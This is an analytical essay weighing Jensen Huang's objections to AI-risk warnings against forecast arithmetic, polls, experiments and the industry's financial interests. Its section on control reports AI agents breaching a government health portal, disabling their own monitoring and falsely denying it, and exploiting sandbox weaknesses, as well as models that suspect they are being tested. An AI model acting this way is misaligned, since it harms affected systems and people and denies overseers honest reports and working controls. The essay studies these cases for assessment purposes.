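If the world reaches the end of 2030 unharmed, Huang will have been right. As a matter of arithmetic, that outcome wouldn't show that Hinton had been wrong, though many people would say it did.

Take Hinton's lower figure of 10% and spread it over 20 years. Assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of getting through all 20 years is

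(1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.90, so *r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/20) ≈ 0.53%.

The chance of getting through the first four years is then 0.90^(4/20), or about 98%, compared with 100% on Huang's forecast. Four safe years are almost equally likely under both forecasts, so they are weak evidence for choosing between them. Someone who first thought the zero and 10% forecasts equally likely to be right would now give zero a 50.5% chance. Even 20 safe years would raise that only to about 53%.

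This result depends on assuming a constant risk, but most people who warn about AI expect the danger to grow as the systems become more capable. If the risk rose steadily from zero over the 20 years, there would be a 99.6% chance of getting through the first four safely, so doing so would be even weaker evidence against the forecast. It would be stronger evidence against a forecast that put the danger early. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade implies at most about a 96% chance of four safe years if the risk is constant, so four safe years would still barely test it. If 2030 passed without a catastrophe, a forecast of near-certain doom by then would have failed, and Huang would be entitled to say so.

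By the same calculation, Hinton's 10% comes to roughly 2% for the period Huang was talking about, so their views are closer than they sound.

### The price of saying zero

The logarithmic score is one of the most common rules for scoring probability forecasts. In one version, the forecaster's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Forecasters who want to keep their average penalty low do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

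| Chance given to catastrophe by 2030 | Penalty if it doesn't happen | Penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.021 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | unlimited |

If nothing happens, a forecast of zero scores only 0.021 better than a forecast of 2.1%. If the catastrophe comes, the penalty for zero is unlimited, and no number of earlier successes can make up for it. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored almost as well as zero if nothing happened, without risking an unlimited penalty.

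The unlimited penalty depends on the choice of rule. The Brier score, also in common use, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so a forecast of zero can lose at most one point. Both rules also assume that someone survives to score the forecast. But zero is a problem however forecasts are scored, because under the ordinary rules of probability, a person who gives an event a probability of exactly zero can never raise it, whatever the evidence. Huang has said that he would shut labs down if they couldn't contain their experiments, so he evidently thinks that evidence could change his mind. He most likely meant a very small number, and it would help to know how small.

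This weakens Huang's argument that the people warning about AI have a poor record. "Their track record is literally horrible," he told Klein, as Scribner reported, and he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The absence of a catastrophe so far can't be part of that record, for the reason just given. Even if a forecaster correctly gave each of ten unrelated warnings a 10% chance of coming true, there would be about a 35% chance that none of them did.

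Hinton, by contrast, gave a deadline for his forecast about radiologists and called the result "completely obvious". If that meant 95% confidence, he would receive a heavy penalty of 3.0 under the logarithmic score. Huang is right to trust Hinton less because of this failure. But distrusting Hinton only returns us to what we would have believed without him, which for most people should be something like the panel's figures. His mistake about radiologists is no reason to lower those figures to zero. The mathematical forecasts that came true earlier than expected also show that people who expect less from AI have made mistakes.

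### What 2026 showed about control

The chance of a catastrophe depends partly on whether developers can control the systems they build, and there is now evidence on this question. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

Nineteen cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many times the agents ran. Out of many millions of tasks, nineteen would be a tiny rate, but the count includes only the cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. The cluster in early summer might mean that the company has since fixed the problem, or that later cases hadn't come to light yet.

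One of the June incidents makes the second explanation plausible. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both descriptions seem fair, because the harm was small, but an agent breached a government system and the government didn't know for about three months.

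On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software monitoring them, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Huang would treat all of these cases as engineering faults, and they may be. But an engineer who can't explain a fault can't be sure of having fixed it, and these faults weakened the monitoring a company would use to find other faults.

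Anthropic's results for its newest model are more encouraging. In November it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Its researchers had put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether it would exploit the weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This large drop is good evidence for Huang's belief that engineers can fix specific faults once they know what to look for, although they have not eliminated this one.

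A low rating for one model doesn't contradict a high forecast for the next decade, since the forecast is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The rating is also Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and it rests on tests that the model may recognize. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, by the UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

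A model that considers whether it is being tested isn't necessarily convinced that it is, and the figure doesn't show that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. But testers can't easily find out whether it does. Suppose they run 1,000 tests, and in 960 of them the model considers that it may be under evaluation. Only the other 40 show how it acts when the thought doesn't arise. If it behaves perfectly in all 40, the true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers could therefore see no misbehaviour in 1,000 tests and still be unable to rule out a fault that would appear every day once millions of people were using the model.

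Together, the incidents are strong evidence that developers don't fully control their present systems. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because agents would probably have escaped from a few sandboxes whether or not the world was heading for disaster. If such incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, they would raise a 10% estimate of catastrophe to about 18%. If they were equally likely in both, the estimate would stay at 10%. Nobody knows the right ratio, and the incidents may even be more likely in a safe world, since an embarrassing breach gives a company a reason to build a better sandbox.

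## Do the warnings frighten the public, and does the fear do harm?

Even accurate warnings can do harm. Huang says that AI leaders' warnings have frightened the public, and that the fear steers young people away from good careers and discourages people from using AI and investing in safety. Americans are uneasy about AI, but the warnings are only one possible cause. It is even harder to show that the unease has had the effects he describes than to show what caused it.

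### What Americans tell pollsters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys for the research site Our World in Data. It uses only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join online can be very inaccurate. The table includes three of the five, by Quinnipiac University, Pew Research Center and Ipsos. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the fourth poll in the table, by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

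| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
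| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

The wording of a survey affects its results, since many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one. But all five surveys in Roser's comparison found more people negative than positive. The concern is also bipartisan, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in Pew's survey more concerned than excited.

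People also worry about extinction. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question is about what AI "could potentially" do, so even someone who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably be very concerned.

The percentages are lower when polls ask about human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about technology in general and found 41% concerned that some technology would end the human race and 45% not concerned.

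The polls show widespread concern but not panic. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. People who were frightened in the ordinary sense would presumably care more about what the government did. Many of the voters who called extinction likely may have been giving a quick answer to a question they had hardly thought about.

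### Where the unease comes from

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Almost the whole rise therefore came in a single year. Around that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement in May 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Based on the timing, either event could have caused the rise, or ChatGPT may have produced both the unease and the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment, and that the fast development that followed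 led more people to worry about catastrophe.

After 2023 the warnings grew louder, but Pew's figure barely changed. This weakens Huang's claim, because the figure should have kept rising if each new warning frightened more people. He could reply that the warnings had already frightened everyone they were going to frighten. Pew's question also doesn't measure whether people who were already concerned have become terrified.

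Two polls give no sign of a surge in public alarm after Coxon resigned publicly and Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Comparing them is a rough test of whether such warnings strongly affect the public. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75%, against 65% for AP-NORC, but the two polls are too different to show that people calmed down.

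Fear about jobs did rise. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities went from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own jobs went from 21% to 30%. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs in May 2025, so this increase fits Huang's account better than anything else in the polls. But companies were also blaming AI for layoffs in those months, and young people in exposed occupations were having trouble getting hired.

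Some people worry about jobs for reasons that have little to do with Amodei, whose forecast was about office workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quoted Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

Much of the hostility is about electricity. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found less opposition, at 49%, but its survey offered a neutral option, which 30% chose.

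RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% supported a local data centre. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. People who object to a higher bill would still object if Huang persuaded every executive in the industry to stop mentioning extinction.

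People also worry about harm they have already seen technology cause. More people in the YouGov survey were concerned about misinformation (84%), privacy (83%) and children's development (79%) than about the end of the human race (41%). In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and some of that distrust probably comes from using the products.

Second-hand impressions may also matter. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves personally, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Alarming coverage could explain this gap, since people know their own lives directly but learn about society largely from the news. The gap could also arise because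 people think that they will cope and others won't.

Politics may also affect how people react to warnings about AI. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's September poll. Some Republicans may have followed Trump, who called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax that month. But the gap may not have widened as much as these figures suggest, because the two pollsters use different methods and Pew had already found Democrats more worried in June. If people take their opinion of AI from politicians they trust, the same warning could frighten supporters of one party while supporters of the other dismiss it.

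More polls of this kind won't show what is causing the fear. Nearly everyone has heard some warnings, so there is no group that hasn't heard them to compare with, and people who follow the warnings closely may do so because they were already worried. The news, products, layoffs and warnings also changed over the same period. Separating their effects requires an experiment in which researchers randomly choose who sees a warning.

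### What happens when people read a warning

The largest such experiments are by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

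The headlines about extinction slightly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The larger increase is about 7% of the scale's range.

The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale's range. That result could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes a few false positives likely, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for this.

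So Huang is right that warnings about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous. But reading five alarming headlines in a row changed the average rating only slightly, and the experiments measured what people believed about AI's capabilities rather than how afraid they were. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted.

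The total effect of the warnings may be larger than this. By 2024 everyone in the control group had lived through a year of stories about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines. Years of repetition might also have a larger effect than a few minutes of reading. On the other hand, participants had to look at the headlines, whereas most people scroll past them in ordinary life.

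Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now. Huang makes a version of this complaint when he calls the predictions a "distraction". The experiments found little evidence of such an effect. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. People in every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

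Later experiments suggest that warning people about extinction is a poor way to get them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and extinction came last in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a March 2026 trial in which the research organization Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14.

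A low score doesn't prove that people weren't frightened, because someone can be too frightened to act or can think that nothing would help. Still, Huang objects to predictions about both extinction and jobs, and these results suggest that if either is alarming the public, it is more likely to be the one about jobs.

Smaller studies report much bigger effects, but they are less reliable. In Wilson's pilot, 79% of people said they had become more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. People who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. It is better to compare the answers of a group that read the warning with those of a group that didn't.

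*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people surveyed before and after a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%, but they chose from ranges 20 points wide, so the median could only move in steps of 20 points. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

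Campaigners now test their messages as advertisers do. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious had groups of conservative and liberal men and women react moment by moment to messages about AI. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and only then to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the public would respond, but the recommended order agrees with the larger experiments.

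*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this sort of research. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but not for organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. This is a better objection than Huang's because it doesn't depend on the messages being false. The attack on Hugging Face happened, so describing it meets Huang's standard of not making things up. But a campaign can still mislead people if it chooses true stories because they are alarming and leaves out how common or serious the problem is.

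### Careers

Huang's favourite example of harm is a young person who gives up a good career. In an interview in the spring of 2026, he imagined what would happen "if we convinced all the young college graduates to not be software engineers" and the country then needed more of them than ever. Ma (2026) added in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* that data from the hiring site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers. Scribner reported that in September Huang also worried that young people might skip college, and told alarmists not to imagine they were "doing a social good".

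Both remarks are about what could happen. The job forecasts have harmed students only if the students believed them, changed their plans because of them, and would have been better off with their original plans. That last condition depends on whether the forecasts are right. If Amodei's is right, a student who avoids one of the threatened occupations has benefited from the warning.

Radiology is the best example for Huang's claim, because Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad and the profession is now short of staff. But the shortage doesn't show that students took the advice. Caseloads have risen so much that hospitals could have run short of radiologists even if every student had ignored Hinton.

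The number of new radiologists also depends on how many training places there are. Suppose a country has 1,000 places a year and 1,500 applicants. If a frightening forecast puts off 300 applicants, the remaining 1,200 can still fill every place, so patients have just as many radiologists. The 300 may have lost a career they would have enjoyed, and the profession may have lost some of its best candidates. If the forecast puts off 700, 200 places stay empty and the shortage gets worse. So it matters whether places went unfilled after 2016, as well as whether students told researchers that AI had put them off.

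Computing is harder to judge because students have heard that AI will write all the code and can also see recent graduates struggling to find work. A student who switches to nursing after watching an older brother send out 200 applications is responding to the job market, and would probably have switched even if Amodei had never spoken. Indeed's figures don't resolve this, since rising overall demand for software engineers doesn't help beginners if employers want experience.

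Comparing student applications in radiology and programming could help separate the effect of alarming forecasts from that of a weak job market. Both fields have had such forecasts, but radiology had plenty of jobs, while programming has had few openings for beginners. If applications fell in both fields, the forecasts are probably to blame, but if they fell only in programming, students were mostly responding to the job market.

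Young Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that in the 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good. Among all adults the share was nearly 40%, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had improved for the two previous years (Gallup, 2026), when people were already warning about extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Generation Z was the generation most pessimistic about jobs.

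British students seem more cheerful about AI. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presents a survey in which about six in ten male university students and four in ten female students thought AI was good for humanity, compared with only 30% of men and 18% of women among the British public as a whole. If the warnings alone had turned young Americans against AI, they should have done the same to British students, who hear the same American executives on the same social media.

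### Use of AI

Huang's remedy for public fear of AI is for people to use it. "I would advocate that everybody use AI," he said in June, in Associated Press' *In Interview with AP, Nvidia's Jensen Huang Urges Americans to Use AI* (2026). "Just go engage it." His argument about workers and countries falling behind holds only if fear keeps people from using AI.

In the United States, AI use has grown quickly even as opinions of it have worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Daily use rose from 14% to 21%. At work, the share who never used it fell from 58% to 45%. This period began just before Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and included the debate that followed.

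Huang could argue that use would have grown even faster without the warnings, and these figures can't rule that out. But the growth limits how much harm fear could have done. If 13 of every 100 adults started using AI for everyday purposes within seven months, fear was not a serious obstacle for them, though it may have been for some of the 38 who still weren't using it.

People who don't use AI think worse of it. In March 2026, 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). Among those who had seen other people use AI but had never used it themselves, the figure was 62%. Their low opinion may have kept them from trying it, or people who try AI may find it useful and come to like it. Something else could also explain both the low opinion and the lack of use, such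 as a job in which AI is no help and looks mainly like a threat.

A much bigger survey by Gallup and Microsoft, covering 37 countries, also found that people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs".

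Comparing countries makes Huang's argument look weaker. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gallup also found high levels of worry in Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Ireland, New Zealand and Malta. It called the combination of heavy use and heavy worry in rich countries the "Paradox of the Worried West".

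The paradox is possible because a pattern among people needn't hold among countries. Suppose 60% of people in country A use AI, and half of the users and 70% of the non-users are worried, so 58% of the country is worried. In country B only 30% use AI, and 20% of the users and 40% of the non-users are worried, so 34% of the country is worried. In each country, worry is 20 points lower among users than among non-users. But country A has twice the share of users and is much more worried overall. Something besides use, such as wealth or distrust of companies, must be making both groups in A more worried.

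In Palestine and Egypt, the explanation may be stress unrelated to AI. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may carry some of it into their answers about a new technology. The same could be true of Americans, although Gault also pointed out that they had spent months hearing company insiders say AI might end all life on Earth.

Ipsos found a similar regional divide in the 32 countries it surveyed in 2026, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranked Americans among the most pessimistic, even though people largely regard the United States as the frontrunner in AI. This is some evidence against Huang's view that a country needs enthusiasm to lead. However, the United States may have gained its lead when its public was more enthusiastic,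 and public pessimism could still cause it to fall behind.

Britain, another worried country, has also taken up AI fast. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, more than half of British adults had used generative AI in the previous year, and about a quarter used it every week at work. The institute wants to build public trust so that people will adopt more of the socially useful applications. Its claim about trust is more modest than Huang's and easier to believe. A person may use a chatbot to draft an email but refuse to let AI read a medical scan or handle a benefit claim, so fear could slow the uses that matter most even while overall use keeps rising.

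To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or two and see whether they started worrying about AI before or after they started avoiding it. They could also show warnings to a random half of a group and record how much each half used AI afterward. If trying AI makes people less afraid, Huang's advice to "just go engage it" would do more for adoption than his advice to other executives about their tone.

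### Money

Huang's claim that fear reduces investment in safety has the least evidence behind it. He made it in January as a general argument and gave no figures. Testing it would require knowing how much the labs spend on safety each year, and whether they spent less when the public was more alarmed. Huang's own estimate of how the labs divide their effort covers only one point in time.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experimental results count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leave open how such talk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Those effects may differ because a safety team with a fixed budget has to choose between two concerns, while a person can worry about both at once.

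Some critics of the warnings believe, contrary to Huang, that talk of extinction increases investment by making AI sound powerful. That is also doubtful if ChatGPT attracted the money. Both claims are about total investment in AI, not how much of it went to safety.

Public hostility has clearly hurt the industry by holding up construction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post that described the British trial, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centres in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Residents mostly objected to power bills, water use and noise. The post contrasts them with PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, whose largest protest drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. A single petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures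 and stopped the project.

One of Huang's own examples suggests that fear can improve safety. He told the Associated Press in June that people once portrayed cars as killing children, and that society responded by building sidewalks and crosswalks and keeping children from playing in the street. He meant that people get used to new technology. But crosswalks cost money, and in his telling, people built them because they feared what cars would do to their children.

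## Who gains from warning and who gains from reassurance

Between July and September 2026, Huang made three different accusations about what people who warn about AI stand to gain. His critics answer that no company gains more than Nvidia from an unworried public. Both sides have a point, because most people with inside knowledge of frontier AI also earn money from it.

### Rules that favour the labs

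In July, Huang told Axios that some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage". This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, a Trump adviser who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March, used the term for the plan Amodei published in November.

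Safety rules can protect established companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large firms. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half its revenue on them. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and at that rate would spend less than 0.1%.

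By July, Amodei had asked for a good deal of regulation. His June proposals included mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The November plan went further and would let the government stop labs from training models as well as releasing them. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, called this close to "a license to train".

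Those rules would apply to Anthropic as much as to anyone, and the start-up in the example probably wouldn't be building a frontier model. Firms just behind the leaders have the most to fear, along with developers of open-weight models, who can't recall what they have released. A company also gains an advantage when the law requires what it already does. Anthropic has already let outside evaluators in, so a law requiring every lab to do so would demand little extra from it.

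Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. That shows persistence but does little to rebut the accusation. The details of the November plan are a better rebuttal. According to Parekh, Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company seeking one convenient regulator would normally want a federal law that stops states from going further.

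Huang's charge is strongest when applied to Chinese models. According to Axios, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs lobbied Washington during the panic over Kimi to shut those models out. Their complaints about copying may be fair, but a ban would also rid them of cheap competitors.

President Trump has raised an objection that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. He asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, if strong, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the effect, the labs are either not seeking an advantage or misjudging how to get one.

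People can distrust the AI labs and still want rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Demand for security products

Huang made his second charge on 10 September at a Goldman Sachs conference, two days after Coxon's resignation. He said people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products". Bomey reported that he also said any company would like its market to be "hysterical" about its product.

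Huang was speaking about the cybersecurity industry and didn't name a lab. His charge is hard to apply to Anthropic because of the company's limits on access to Claude Mythos, which Huang himself wanted lifted. A company that frightens people into buying a product doesn't usually refuse to sell it to most of them. It might do so for a while to build demand, but Huang would need some evidence that Anthropic planned this.

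Eighteen days after the conference, Nvidia released its own security product for AI agents, the Open Agent Safety Platform. By Huang's reasoning, Nvidia therefore also had a motive to exaggerate the danger. But a company can profit from warnings about a real danger, and the attack on Hugging Face did happen.

### Relief from antitrust and liability law

Huang made the third charge in his September interview with CBS. In the passage Hong quotes, he said of the AI leaders, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He meant antitrust and product liability law, and the labs' record differs on each.

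A lab may slow down on its own, but labs that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes both men. So Huang is right about Amodei, though his request was narrow, and wrong to speak as if all the AI leaders had made it.

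Sacks answered the two chief executives on 13 September. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they didn't want superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest course was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But the purpose of a waiver would be to allow rivals to make that kind of agreement.

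Five days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly approved of it. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

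The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives publicly praising an idea is thin evidence of one. The plaintiffs disagree with Huang about the danger. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. They object to the companies going ahead without an antitrust exemption, but not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption.

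The suit over the labs' public support for a slowdown came only six days later, which makes Amodei's request look more reasonable. But a broad exemption might take away customers' right to bring such a case. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for Amodei's safety conversations, but probably not for a binding limit on the pace of progress.

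Huang's charge is weaker on liability. Sacks accused the labs of wanting an approval process that would supersede product liability. That worry is sensible, because a company that harmed someone could argue that the government's approval showed it had done all the law required. But Amodei's November plan rules this out. Parekh reports that he thinks complying with the rules shouldn't shield AI companies from liability. Altman has been vaguer. He welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", which could replace stricter state laws, although he didn't ask for that.

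### What the labs stand to gain

Anthropic applied to go public in October. As Karpf noted, it had been advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, about the size of the American economy. That is the revenue it could earn if every possible customer bought AI. A market that big exists only if AI can do a large part of the work people now do, so Amodei's forecast about jobs and his company's pitch to investors share a premise. This is the best evidence for calling the warnings advertising, but a company that believed the premise would also be expected to tell everybody the same thing.

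The commercial effect of a slowdown on Anthropic is hard to predict. If the company is ahead of its competitors, as Karpf thinks, it benefits when they all agree to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give the labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Fortune reports that it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It needs fast revenue growth to cover that spending, so a slowdown that reduced what it could sell would be dangerous for it.

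### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia's interest is easier to identify. On 17 November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is roughly $108 billion, so a rule that cut data-centre orders by a tenth would cost Nvidia nearly $11 billion in revenue a quarter.

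In September, Amodei suggested two ways of pacing AI. One was to limit the computing power that labs use for research on new capabilities. The other, which he preferred by November, was to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds wouldn't. Huang's language was harshest in September, when Amodei suggested the cap. The timing suggests that the proposal may have influenced him, but Huang had already been complaining about alarmism for over a year. His own remedy, moving computing power from capabilities to testing, would cost Nvidia nothing because labs would still have to buy the chips.

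Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* discusses an April 2026 interview that gives more figures. Nvidia had about $100 billion in purchase commitments to its suppliers and expected them to reach $250 billion, so a fall in demand would leave it paying for parts it couldn't use. About 60% of its revenue came from the five biggest cloud companies.

That concentration helps to explain Huang's enthusiasm for open-weight models. Some of those cloud companies design their own chips, which gives them an alternative to Nvidia. If anyone can download a good model for free, thousands of smaller firms will want hardware to run it on, and few of them can design a chip. But free models threaten the revenue of labs that charge for access to theirs.

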